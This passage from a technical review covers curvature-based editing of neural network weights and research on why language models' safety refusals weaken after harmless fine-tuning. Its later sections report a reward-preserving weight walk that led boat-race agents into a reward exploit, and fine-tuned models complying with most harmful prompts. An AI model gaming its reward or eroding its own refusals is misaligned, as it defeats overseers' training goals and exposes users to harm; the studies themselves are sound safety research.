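This also changes the value for any other key that overlaps with k₁. Over many edits, the disturbances add up.

*AlphaEdit* (2024), by Junfeng Fang and colleagues, restricts the change to directions that the preserved keys don't use. Let the columns of K₀ be keys for knowledge the model should keep. The eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalues near zero span the approximate null space, and P is the projection onto it. Every edit has the form ΔP, so it leaves the value of a preserved key almost unchanged. Within that restriction, the method minimises

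‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖² + λ‖ΔP‖².

K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values, and K_p holds the keys of earlier edits. The first term fits the new facts, the second protects earlier edits, and the third keeps the change small. The sum is quadratic in Δ, so one formula gives the minimizing Δ without gradient descent.

*Moir* (2026) points out that K₀K₀ᵀ estimates the input factor M_in of K-FAC, the layer-by-layer approximation of G. AlphaEdit therefore accounts for which inputs are common in the preserved text, but not for which outputs of the layer affect the model's predictions. When an edit must produce exact values for its new keys, the output factor does not affect the smallest solution.

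Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the method's main scores. After they applied 2,000 edits from CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts, to Llama-3-8B, the model rated the new answer as more likely than the old one in 99.3 percent of cases. Its score on related facts about other subjects, which should not have changed, fell from 89.5 to 69.0 percent. After 5,000 edits, the success rate for new answers was 48 to 49 percent on all four models tested at that scale, about what guessing between two answers would give. GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, scored 97.8 percent after 10,000 edits, but they could not tell whether this recovery was real.

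Among newer models, the method worked on Qwen2.5 but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, possibly because their layers are built differently. The edited models also generated incoherent text, and Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the method or the published code was the cause.

The damage to related facts suggests that the null space AlphaEdit uses is a loose approximation. *FisherEdit* (2026) supports this. It plots the projection matrix P for every edited layer and finds it close to the identity matrix, so the projection removes almost nothing from an edit. Much of AlphaEdit's protection would then have to come from its two penalty terms. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) argues that the projection is redundant even in theory, because an edit driven by a new key already lies in the null space. That is true only if the new key barely overlaps with the preserved ones.

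### CrispEdit's constraint and energy threshold

Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, replace the activations with the curvature of the loss. They choose a reference text that stands for the abilities to preserve, and pose editing as a constrained problem:

minimise L_edit(w) while D(w, w₀) ≤ ε,

where D measures how far the model's behaviour on the reference text has moved. In the simplest version, D is the change in the loss on that text. If w₀ is a minimum, D is about ½dᵀ(Hessian)d, and a step in the flat subspace hardly changes it.

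An energy threshold γ between 0 and 1 defines that subspace. Sort the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, and let k be the smallest number of them that add up to at least the fraction γ of the total. CrispEdit removes the first k eigenvectors from every gradient:

g_proj = P_γ g, where P_γ projects onto eigenvectors k + 1 to P.

CrispEdit's threshold γ sets a share of the total curvature to block, rather than a cutoff for individual eigenvalues. In the earlier example, ten outliers of 10 and ten million eigenvalues of 0.00001 add up to 200. With γ = 0.5, CrispEdit blocks only the ten outliers. With γ = 0.9, it also blocks eight million directions of negligible curvature, and with γ = 0.4, it leaves two outliers unblocked.

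The projection limits the direction of the change but not its length, so the algorithm never enforces ε. In practice, a low learning rate and early stopping keep the change small.

### Removing the need for a converged model

Language models are not at a minimum of the loss on any particular text, so the gradient term in the expansion doesn't vanish. Ikram and colleagues avoid it by choosing a different D, the average over the reference examples of a *Bregman divergence*. If ℓ is the penalty on one example and f(w) is the model's output on it, this is

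ℓ(f(w)) − ℓ(f(w₀)) − ∇ℓ(f(w₀))ᵀ(f(w) − f(w₀)).

D is the change in the penalty minus the part that is linear in the outputs. Its gradient with respect to the weights is Jᵀ[∇ℓ(f(w)) − ∇ℓ(f(w₀))], which is zero at w₀ however well the model was trained. Differentiating again gives JᵀAJ plus a term that contains the same difference in brackets. That term also vanishes at w₀, so the Hessian of D there is exactly G.

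For squared error, the divergence is the function-matching loss that Huang and colleagues used. For softmax cross-entropy, Xiao and colleagues show that it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old predictions to the new ones. Neither divergence depends on the labels, so the constraint limits changes to all of the model's predictions, including the wrong ones.

If training of the two-weight network stops at (0.9, 0.9), the divergence has no curvature along (1, −1), but the ordinary loss has curvature 0.19 in that direction.

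### Why the curvature null space is at least as large

Ikram and colleagues prove that any change to one layer that leaves its outputs on the reference examples unchanged also lies in the null space of that layer's G. Write the model's output on example i as F(Whᵢ), where hᵢ is the layer's input and F stands for everything after the layer. By the chain rule, a small change ΔW changes the output by

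Jᵢ ΔW = (Jacobian of F) · ΔWhᵢ.

If ΔWhᵢ = 0 for every example, every change JᵢΔW is zero. The quadratic form for G is a sum of terms (JᵢΔW)ᵀAᵢ(JᵢΔW), so it is zero too. Because G has no negative eigenvalues, GΔW must then be zero.

A rule based on activations can restrict directions that have no curvature, such as changes to the incoming weights of a hidden unit whose outgoing weights are all zero. Ikram and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit's null space is a strict subset of theirs, but they prove only that it is no larger. In the last layer of a network trained with squared error, F has no effect and the two null spaces are the same.

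The proof also concerns exact null spaces, while both methods use approximate ones, which need not be nested. CrispEdit's approximation of G illustrates this.

### The masked projection

For the earlier example of a layer with 64 million weights, a projection matrix would be as large as the layer's block of G. CrispEdit uses K-FAC, which ignores curvature between layers, and never builds the projection. If U_in and U_out hold the eigenvectors of K-FAC's two factors, with eigenvalues μⱼ and λᵢ, the steps for the gradient E of one layer are:

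1. Rotate the gradient into the eigenvectors: C = U_outᵀ E U_in. Entry (i, j) of C is the component along a direction with estimated curvature λᵢμⱼ.
2. Set to zero every entry of C whose λᵢμⱼ is above the cutoff that γ implies.
3. Rotate back: E_proj = U_out C U_inᵀ.

The program stores two matrices of eigenvectors and a mask of ones and zeros, about 336 million entries for this layer, and can reuse them for later edits.

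In a small example, the output factor has eigenvalues 10 and 0.01, and the input factor has eigenvalues 1 and 0.1. With γ = 0.95, CrispEdit removes two of the four directions. An activation projection that also removes two must remove one whole input direction.

| Output direction | Input direction | Estimated curvature | Activation projection | CrispEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 10 | Removes | Removes |
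| First | Second | 1 | Keeps | Removes |
| Second | First | 0.01 | Removes | Keeps |
| Second | Second | 0.001 | Keeps | Keeps |

The activation projection leaves open a direction 100 times sharper than one it closes, since it cannot see the output factor.

### Editing in sequence

Edits often arrive over time, and each round should preserve the earlier ones. After applying each batch of edits, the sequential version, CrispEdit-Seq, computes the two K-FAC factors on that batch and adds them to a running average that includes the factors from the reference text. The next round uses the combined factors for its projection. Storage stays constant, and the old edit data can be discarded.

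Ikram and colleagues compute the factors for the edits on the question and the answer together. When they used only the answer, success on one dataset fell from 71 percent to 12 percent. They suspect that K-FAC's assumption of independent tokens is responsible, but did not establish this.

### From MNIST to Fashion-MNIST

Ikram and colleagues first compared the projections on a network small enough that they could compute its curvature exactly. They trained LeNet-5, a convolutional network, to 99 percent test accuracy on MNIST digits, then trained it on Fashion-MNIST, projecting the gradients to preserve the MNIST loss. They recomputed the projection whenever the weights had changed by more than 25 percent, and varied γ from about 0.2 to 0.9999999 to measure each method's tradeoff between MNIST and Fashion-MNIST accuracy.

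The full Hessian gave the best trade-off. The Gauss-Newton matrix came close, and K-FAC and EK-FAC followed it reasonably well. The activation projection that Adam-NSCL uses was clearly worse. This is good evidence for using curvature rather than activations, but it comes from one small network and a single pair of tasks, and K-FAC is applied to far larger layers in language models.

### Three thousand edits to Llama-3-8B

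In their main experiment, Ikram and colleagues edited one feed-forward matrix in each of five layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that Meta released in 2024. They estimated the curvature from 10,000 samples of Wikipedia text. They then applied 3,000 edits from each of three datasets: ZsRE, a set of factual questions; CounterFact; and WikiBigEdit, which draws on real changes to Wikidata. The edited model generated free-form answers, and another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether they were right.

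The table shows the percentage of edits that succeeded, first with a short template instructing the model to answer the question and then with the question alone. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, GSM8K has school math problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. "Fine-tuning" is ordinary training on the edits without a projection.

| Dataset | Method | Success, with template | Success, question alone | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
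|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unedited model | – | – | 69.5 | 73.5 | 69.3 |
| ZsRE | Fine-tuning | 46.8 | 9.9 | 69.3 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| ZsRE | AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 45.5 | 47.7 |
| ZsRE | CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 76.0 | 67.9 |
| ZsRE | CrispEdit-Seq | 71.1 | 72.8 | 67.8 | 74.0 | 70.2 |
| CounterFact | Fine-tuning | 12.3 | 1.6 | 67.4 | 18.0 | 22.7 |
| CounterFact | AlphaEdit | 74.9 | 50.5 | 47.4 | 37.5 | 32.9 |
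| CounterFact | CrispEdit | 79.4 | 38.4 | 69.3 | 76.5 | 67.5 |
| CounterFact | CrispEdit-Seq | 66.5 | 39.1 | 67.9 | 73.0 | 68.5 |
| WikiBigEdit | Fine-tuning | 23.3 | 4.2 | 69.5 | 59.0 | 49.4 |
| WikiBigEdit | AlphaEdit | 72.9 | 73.9 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 61.6 |
| WikiBigEdit | CrispEdit | 77.0 | 28.4 | 69.3 | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| WikiBigEdit | CrispEdit-Seq | 66.7 | 40.8 | 69.2 | 73.0 | 68.8 |

Unlike the two competing methods, CrispEdit kept the model's general abilities almost intact. The gap on GSM8K and IFEval is far larger than chance could explain, even though a GSM8K score on 200 problems has a standard error of about 3 points. CrispEdit made the ZsRE edits in about four minutes, while AlphaEdit needed more than seven hours.

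Fine-tuning's success rate was low partly because the fine-tuned model often repeated the right answer until it reached the length limit, and the judge marked such answers wrong. Under the older test, which supplies the right answer's earlier words and its length, fine-tuning scored 99.1 percent on ZsRE, level with CrispEdit.

Several results favour AlphaEdit. When the question was asked on its own, AlphaEdit succeeded far more often than CrispEdit on WikiBigEdit and clearly more often on CounterFact. CrispEdit-Seq was somewhat better there than CrispEdit but still worse than AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit also damaged related facts less on CounterFact, again under the older test. The unedited model scored 89.4 percent on these facts, compared with 69.1 percent after editing with AlphaEdit and 55.2 percent with CrispEdit.

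We would expect this loss of related facts from the work of Merullo and colleagues. Few Wikipedia passages use any one rare fact, so CrispEdit can overwrite it. The loss would barely lower scores on MMLU and GSM8K.

The choice of settings may also favor CrispEdit. Ikram and colleagues set γ to 0.7 for ZsRE and 0.9 for the other two datasets, at or near the value that gave the highest success in their comparison, but took the settings for competing methods from a public library. Results also varied with γ, although they describe the method as robust to it. On CounterFact, a γ of 0.5 cut the GSM8K score to 43.5. On ZsRE, raising γ to 0.99 cut success to 37.8 percent while MMLU stayed at 69.4. The ZsRE result fits the calculation with the ten million tiny eigenvalues, in which a high γ excludes many directions that were safe to use.

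CrispEdit can work with little reference text. With γ at 0.9 on ZsRE, 50 samples kept the IFEval score at 68.3, but 10 gave only 48.8. After 10,000 ZsRE edits, CrispEdit's success rate with the template was 77.4 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for AlphaEdit, whose edited model could no longer solve any GSM8K problems.

CrispEdit preserved general abilities less well on a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, whose IFEval score fell from 48.3 to 32.8 after the ZsRE edits. On WikiBigEdit, fine-tuning a single well-chosen layer had a higher success rate than CrispEdit (76.8 against 62.9 percent with the template) and nearly the same general scores.

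### An outside test on larger changes

In November 2026, Xiao and colleagues compared CrispEdit with their own method, CurvDelta. They trained models on about 100,000 examples of mathematics or code instead of repeating the fact-editing experiments, and measured how much factual knowledge survived this much larger change. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B, with new-skill scores averaged over two benchmarks and knowledge scores over three.

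| Method | Mathematics learned | Knowledge kept | Code learned | Knowledge kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0 | 45.6 | 15.9 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 36.0 | 31.7 | 38.5 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with reference text mixed in | 36.6 | 42.5 | 40.3 | 40.8 |
| CrispEdit | 36.0 | 36.9 | 39.3 | 40.3 |
| CurvDelta | 34.7 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 44.4 |

CrispEdit kept more knowledge than fine-tuning after training on mathematics, but no more after training on code. Mixing the reference text into the training data worked better than CrispEdit on both tasks. On Gemma-3-1B, a smaller model, CrispEdit did well, and after training on mathematics it kept more knowledge than any of the nine other methods (23.4, against 24.2 originally). Results were also mixed on unlearning, which aims to make a model forget chosen data. When Llama-3.1-8B had to forget a tenth of a set of fictional authors, its general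 score fell from 62.7 to 42.0 with CrispEdit and 38.9 with fine-tuning, but was 63.2 with CurvDelta.

According to Xiao and colleagues, CrispEdit's steps can leave the flat subspace because it projects the gradient before passing it to Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. In the two-weight network at (2, ½), the flat direction is (2, −½). Adam's first step moves every weight by the same amount, so a projected gradient along (2, −½) becomes a step along (1, −1). If each weight moves by 0.1, the output falls to 0.84 and the loss rises to 0.0128. A step of the same length along the flat direction raises the loss to only about 0.00001.

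CurvDelta avoids this by training an unconstrained matrix δ and adding P_out δ P_in to the original weights, so the total change stays in the chosen subspace whatever the optimiser does. Adam-NSCL also avoids the problem by projecting the update after Adam computes it. When Xiao and colleagues kept CurvDelta's subspace but projected the gradients before Adam, the model forgot the chosen data less well and lost more of its general ability. This comparison changes only the order of the two operations. It is better evidence for their explanation than CurvDelta's lead over CrispEdit, because those two methods also use different subspaces.

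CurvDelta's subspace is smaller because it drops the sharpest directions of both K-FAC factors entirely. In the example with four directions, it would keep only the last. But it needs less memory, and under the K-FAC approximation, it limits each layer's predicted divergence to at most ½κ‖ΔW‖², where κ is the largest curvature left in the subspace. When Xiao and colleagues varied the learning rate and γ on the unlearning task, the measured divergence rose and fell with the bound, but it was larger than the quadratic model predicted.

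## How far flat directions can be followed

Editing methods such as CrispEdit compute a flat subspace at one set of weights and then move the weights. As the weights move further, that subspace describes the loss around them less accurately, so Ikram and colleagues recomputed their projection during the MNIST experiment.

### The flat direction turns

At the minimum (1, 1) of the two-weight network, the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and 2, and the flat direction is (1, −1). The weights (2, ½) compute the same function, but the Hessian there has rows (¼, 1) and (1, 4). Its eigenvalues are 0 and 4.25, and its flat direction is (2, −½), which is 31 degrees from (1, −1). From (2, ½), a step of 0.1 along the new flat direction raises the loss to about 0.000003, while the same step along (1, −1) raises it to 0.006, about 2,000 times as much.

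Suppose we start at (1, 1) and want to raise a to 2 without changing the output. A single step along (1, −1) ends at (2, 0), where the output is zero. Splitting the journey into equal proportional steps, each along the flat direction at the current weights, works much better:

| Steps | Final weights | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | (2, 0.475) | 0.950 | 0.0013 |
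| 100 | (2, 0.498) | 0.995 | 0.000012 |

Each step multiplies a by 1 + t and b by 1 − t, so it multiplies the output by 1 − t². The errors all have the same sign, so they accumulate. Covering the same distance in ten times as many steps cuts the total error about tenfold and the loss about a hundredfold.

### Flat steps with corrections

Huang and colleagues reduce this error further by correcting it along the way. Their method, Hessian Null Space Continuation, starts from a trained network called the anchor. It uses the function-matching loss, which measures how far the outputs have moved from the anchor's on a fixed set of inputs, the *probe set*. Each round has four parts:

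1. Flat step: move the weights a distance η along a direction in the current flat subspace.
2. Restoration: take a few gradient descent steps on the function-matching loss.
3. Check: if the loss is above a ceiling, undo the move, shrink η and recompute the flat subspace.
4. Recomputation: otherwise keep the new weights, and recompute the flat subspace at regular intervals.

In the two-weight network, a flat step of 0.2 from (1, 1) leads to (1.141, 0.859), where the output is 0.98 and the loss is 0.0002. One gradient step of size 0.4 then moves the weights to (1.148, 0.868) and cuts the loss to 0.0000065. The flat direction there is (1.148, −0.868), and the next flat step follows it.

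The direction need not be random. To search for a network with a chosen property, Huang and colleagues express the property as a differentiable score φ and steer along

d = (I + G/μ)⁻¹ ∇φ.

This multiplies the part of φ's gradient along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1/(1 + λ/μ). The factor is close to 1 when λ is far below μ, ½ when λ equals μ, and 0.01 when λ is 99 times μ. An iterative solver finds d from products of G with vectors, so the method doesn't have to compute eigenvectors and always uses the curvature at the current weights. For an image transformer with 22 million weights, one round of the method takes about a minute on one GPU.

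Each part of the method was tested on the recurrent networks whose spectra showed no gap between sharp and flat directions. Steering along the raw gradient of φ without suppressing its sharp components broke the networks within a few dozen rounds, even with restoration. With large flat steps, twelve restoration steps per round lowered the final task loss from 6.6 to 3.6 times the anchor's, but taking smaller flat steps protected the network better than adding restoration steps. Recomputation mattered little for small steps, but without it, large steps made the loss blow up.

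### What has to stay fixed

Huang and colleagues also tested a version of the method that preserves the task loss instead of the outputs. Training had left a small gradient in the recurrent networks, so the task loss still sloped along some flat directions. For 300 steps, they followed the flat direction in which the loss rose fastest, and it grew about tenfold. When they held the outputs fixed, the loss stayed within 10 percent of its original value.

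The difference between preserving the loss and preserving the function was also large in the image transformer. The table compares three walks that held different quantities fixed on 512 ImageNet photographs. It gives the share of photographs that kept their predicted class after each walk had changed the network's internal representations by the same amount.

| Quantity held fixed | Conditions | Predictions kept |
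|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 raw scores for each image | 512,000 | 99.3% |
| The loss on each image | 512 | 87.5% |
| The average loss | 1 | 79.3% |

### Different internals with nearly the same outputs

The recurrent networks' memory task has eight possible states. After ordinary training, each network stored every state as a fixed point, a pattern of activity that stays the same when no input arrives. A random walk through the flat region removed these fixed points. The activity then kept drifting, but it stayed within eight separate regions and moved mainly in directions that do not affect the output. The resulting networks still solved the task with more than 99.9 percent accuracy.

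Steered walks changed the internal activity more than random ones did, while moving the weights less. When Huang and colleagues resumed ordinary training from the steered networks for 8,000 steps, the networks stayed near where the walks had left them. The researchers also steered a network's weights towards zero in another walk, and could then delete 53 of its 64 hidden units without losing any accuracy.

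The experiment on the image transformer measured similarity with CKA, a score that is 1 when two networks arrange the same images in the same way. It steered the weights to lower the highest CKA between any layer of the new network and any layer of the anchor, while holding the outputs fixed on 512 photographs of places. The weights changed by only 1.3 percent and ImageNet accuracy fell by less than 1 percent, but the new representations resembled the anchor's less than those of seven other trained vision models did, and even less than those of an untrained transformer.

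Random changes to the weights that reduced accuracy by as much left CKA above 0.98, so damage alone does not seem to explain the low CKA. A second measure, based on which images are nearest neighbours, also fell, although the walk did not target it. This is good evidence that a trained network's outputs leave its internal representations largely undetermined.

Huang and colleagues also followed flat directions to change how well an image model's features predict the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. The gap between the highest and lowest scores they reached was 0.10, compared with a spread of about 0.07 among seven architectures. On neurons and images they had not used in this process, the gap was only 0.039.

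### Outside the probe set

The method constrains the outputs only on a finite set of probe inputs, so the function can change on other inputs. The recurrent networks agreed with their anchors on ordinary inputs but not on unusual ones. Stronger input signals reduced the accuracy of the network reached by a random walk, but not of the others. As the stretches without input grew longer, the network that Huang and colleagues had steered towards different dynamics began to perform worse before the anchor did.

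For the image transformer, agreement with the anchor was measured on ImageNet and three altered versions of it, including one made of sketches. Networks from the CKA-steered walks made mistakes on largely the same images as the anchor, and agreed with it about as well as copies that had repeated its final training stage with a different random seed. Networks from the walks steered by nearest neighbours agreed with the anchor less, choosing the same class for about 85 percent of ordinary ImageNet images but only about 60 percent of sketches.

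A larger probe set improved agreement on new images and let the representations change more, because the walk stayed under its loss ceiling for longer. Computation per step grew in proportion to the number of probe images.

In a comparison of ten separately trained recurrent networks, every walk also stayed closer to its starting network than to any of the others. Unlike the curves that join separately trained networks, these walks had no fixed second endpoint.

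### Agents with the same reward and different behaviour

An agent that learns by trial and error is trained on its total reward, without a correct output for each input. Huang and colleagues used recorded episodes to estimate how much reward a changed agent would collect. They then changed the agent to choose different actions while keeping the estimated reward constant, recording new episodes every few steps.

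One agent simulated a fly searching for the source of an odour in the wind. The original agent flew straight into the plume and swept from side to side when it lost the scent, while the altered agent followed the plume's edge. The altered agent was at least as successful as the original in the training conditions. When the odour was sparse or the wind noisy, the original failed in every episode and the altered agent succeeded in some. But by step 20 of the walk along flat directions, success rates had fallen sharply in all conditions.

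The other test was a boat race on a small square track. An agent gets 3 points whenever it enters one of four arrow tiles in the clockwise direction and loses 1 point per move. A lap of eight moves earns 12 − 8 = 4 points. An agent that steps on and off the same arrow tile for eight moves also earns 4 points, but makes no progress. Huang and colleagues trained ten agents on actual progress around the track, and all ten learned to circle it. The walks started from these agents and preserved only the points. Three of the ten agents ended up stepping on and off a single tile.

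The experiment shows that weights with the exploit can lie close to weights without it, and that a reward-preserving walk can connect them. It doesn't estimate how often ordinary training would drift into the exploit, because these walks deliberately searched for different behaviour. The agents had fewer than 16,000 weights.

### A theory of why refusals fail

Fine-tuning a language model on harmless data can weaken its earlier training to refuse harmful requests. A geometric theory from 2026 attributes this to curvature, which it measures with the model's Fisher matrix on examples of safe behaviour. The sharp directions of this matrix are those in which a small step changes that behaviour most.

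A random step would do almost no harm. If the step has length s and the model has P weights, the average rise in the loss on safe behaviour is s²/(2P) times the sum of F's eigenvalues. When only a few eigenvalues are large and P is in the billions, this is negligible. Fine-tuning steps are not random, however, and the theory gives conditions under which they end up in the sharp directions. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights, and let Π project onto the sharp directions. The conditions are:

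- Concentration: d eigenvalues of F are at least λ, and the others add up to at most ε.
- Orthogonal start: ‖Πg‖ ≤ ε, so fine-tuning begins almost perpendicular to the sharp directions.
- Coupling: ‖F^(1/2) Π (Hessian_new) g‖ ≥ γ, where Hessian_new is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss.

The proof treats training as gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously along −g. As they move, the gradient itself changes, and after a short time t the displacement is about

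−t g + ½t² (Hessian_new) g.

The first term is harmless because training starts orthogonal to the sharp directions. The second term pushes the weights into those directions by a distance proportional to t², where t is training time, and the loss on safe behaviour depends on the square of that distance. The theory therefore predicts that the loss grows as t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. The damage would be hard to notice at first and would then seem to appear suddenly.

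The theorem assumes that the model's answers on safe examples initially match the ideal ones, although a weaker assumption about the local shape of the loss is enough. It applies only for short times and does not cover batch noise, momentum or the rescaling in optimisers such as Adam.

The theory's developers tested parts of it on models with 1.7 and 3 billion weights. In each layer, the eigenvalues of F fell off steeply, as the concentration condition requires. But they estimated F from only 100 examples, so if each example contributes one gradient, the estimate can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues for any model.

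They also computed an overlap score, the size of a weight change as measured by F. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the score mostly separated the datasets that made models more harmful from those that did not, with one clear exception. It did not do so when they used LoRA, a common technique that restricts weight changes to low-rank matrices. They did not measure the coupling, which takes too much computation, or test the fourth-power law. Their results support a link between movement in the sharp directions and harm, but not the proposed mechanism.

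### Two tasks that test the argument

The proof also has a gap. It estimates the damage with a quadratic formula whose error can be proportional to the cube of the distance moved. That distance is proportional to t, so the error can be proportional to t³, which is larger than t⁴ at short times.

In the two-weight network, for example, suppose the old task requires ab = 1 and training starts at (1, 1). A new task, trained with squared error, requires a² − b² = 3.75. The gradient of the new loss is always a multiple of (a, −b), which is the old task's flat direction at the current weights. Gradient flow therefore follows the curve ab = 1 to (2, ½), which solves both tasks. The old loss stays at zero throughout, even though all the conditions hold at (1, 1), with a coupling γ of 112.5. The weights move along the original sharp direction only because the curve bends that way.

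If the new loss is instead b − a, its gradient is constant, so there is no coupling. The weights move in a straight line to (1 + t, 1 − t), the output becomes 1 − t², and the old loss is t⁴/2. So the fourth-power growth occurs even without the coupling that is supposed to cause it.

A more complete expansion covers both cases. If the old task uses squared error, the old loss starts at zero and g changes no old output to first order, then after a short time

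old loss ≈ (t⁴/8) × average of ‖Jₙ(Hessian_new)g + gᵀKₙg‖²,

where the average is over the old examples. As before, Jₙ and Kₙ contain the first and second derivatives of the outputs. The term with Jₙ comes from the bending of the path, and the term with Kₙ from the bending of the outputs. They are 112.5 and −112.5 for the task that follows the valley, and 0 and −2 for the task that moves in a straight line.

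A fourth-power law is therefore plausible when fine-tuning starts in an exactly flat direction, but coupling alone does not determine the damage. The theory may still describe many real cases, because the two terms are unlikely to cancel by chance across thousands of examples. An extended version allows the sharp subspace to turn and requires the coupling to outweigh the turning. The task that follows the valley does not meet this requirement. The original three conditions, however, do not guarantee damage.

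### Updates projected at every step

The theorem covers plain gradient flow, not a method that projects out the sharp directions at every step. In the limit of tiny steps, with the projection always computed at the current weights, each step d satisfies Jₙd = 0 for every old example, so the old outputs never change. If the new loss is b − a, this method follows the curve ab = 1. If the projection is computed only once, at (1, 1), the method moves along the straight line from the previous example, and the old loss grows as t⁴/2. A projection needs continual updating, as is also noted in the work that developed the theory.

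Practical methods take finite steps and recompute the projection only occasionally, so the subspace turns between updates and higher-order errors build up, as in the table of 1, 10 and 100 steps. They also treat small eigenvalues as zero, so the loss can rise over a long distance even if the direction never turns.

A poor estimate of the subspace may be a bigger problem. Wikipedia text contains few harmful requests followed by refusals, so a projection computed from it could treat the directions that control refusals as flat. The results of Merullo and colleagues on rare facts support this concern. Adding safety examples to the reference data would help, but only if the directions that matter for safety can be separated from those a new task needs. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* tested this in fine-tuned language models and concluded that the safety subspaces are not distinct.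 If so, blocking them would also block some ordinary learning.

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that controlling weight changes alone may not be enough, because drift in either the weights or the activations can lead to harmful outputs. Its method therefore constrains both. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) instead selects fine-tuning data to keep the predicted change, ½dᵀFd, within a budget, but some updates may exceed the budget because the selection is approximate.

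### Curvature before and after harmless fine-tuning

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how the curvature associated with refusals changes in two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They gave both models extra safety training until the models refused every request on a test of harmful prompts. After brief fine-tuning on harmless examples, the models complied with 60 to 86 percent of those prompts, and their MMLU scores fell by 3 to 16 points.

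One study estimated the Fisher matrix for each weight matrix on 100 safety examples and on 100 science questions. In the original Llama model, curvature was more concentrated for safety, where the largest eigenvalue made up 49 percent of the sum of the top 64, compared with 27 percent for science. Safety training then lowered the largest safety eigenvalues by a factor of about 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on harmless data raised the largest safety eigenvalue again in the last layers. In the final feed-forward output matrix, it rose by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for science.

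Guo and colleagues conclude that models still recognise harmful requests after fine-tuning, but that a disturbance in the last layers stops this recognition from producing a refusal. Their curvature measurements are weaker evidence for this than they appear. They used the empirical Fisher, which shrinks when a model gives the target refusal with near certainty and grows again when refusals become less likely, regardless of the true curvature. The 11-fold rise they measured could therefore be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause.

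Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, at the point where it begins its answer, restored 96.9 percent of the original preference for refusal. Only a normalisation step and the conversion to word scores follow that layer, so copying its activity nearly reproduces the safe model's first word. The result would be much the same wherever in the network the change had started.

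The recovery experiments are better evidence that fine-tuning had not erased the safety training. After the brief fine-tuning, ten safety examples were enough to restore refusals to all the test prompts. Starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal phrase, without changing the weights, cut the rate of compliance from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in one version of Llama and from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in another. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* also concludes that fine-tuning does not erase safety behaviour, but it reports that the loss on harmful content keeps its geometric structure, while Guo and colleagues emphasise a change in curvature.

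Restricting the updates reduced the damage but did not prevent it. The Llama model with the most safety training complied with 59.6 percent of harmful prompts after brief ordinary fine-tuning, 42.1 percent after fine-tuning with an optimiser that seeks flat regions, and 11.0 percent after fine-tuning with LoRA. With much more harmless data, the figures rose to 67.6, 49.4 and 31.2 percent. None of these methods projected out the safety directions, so the experiments did not test how well a continually recomputed projection would protect refusals.
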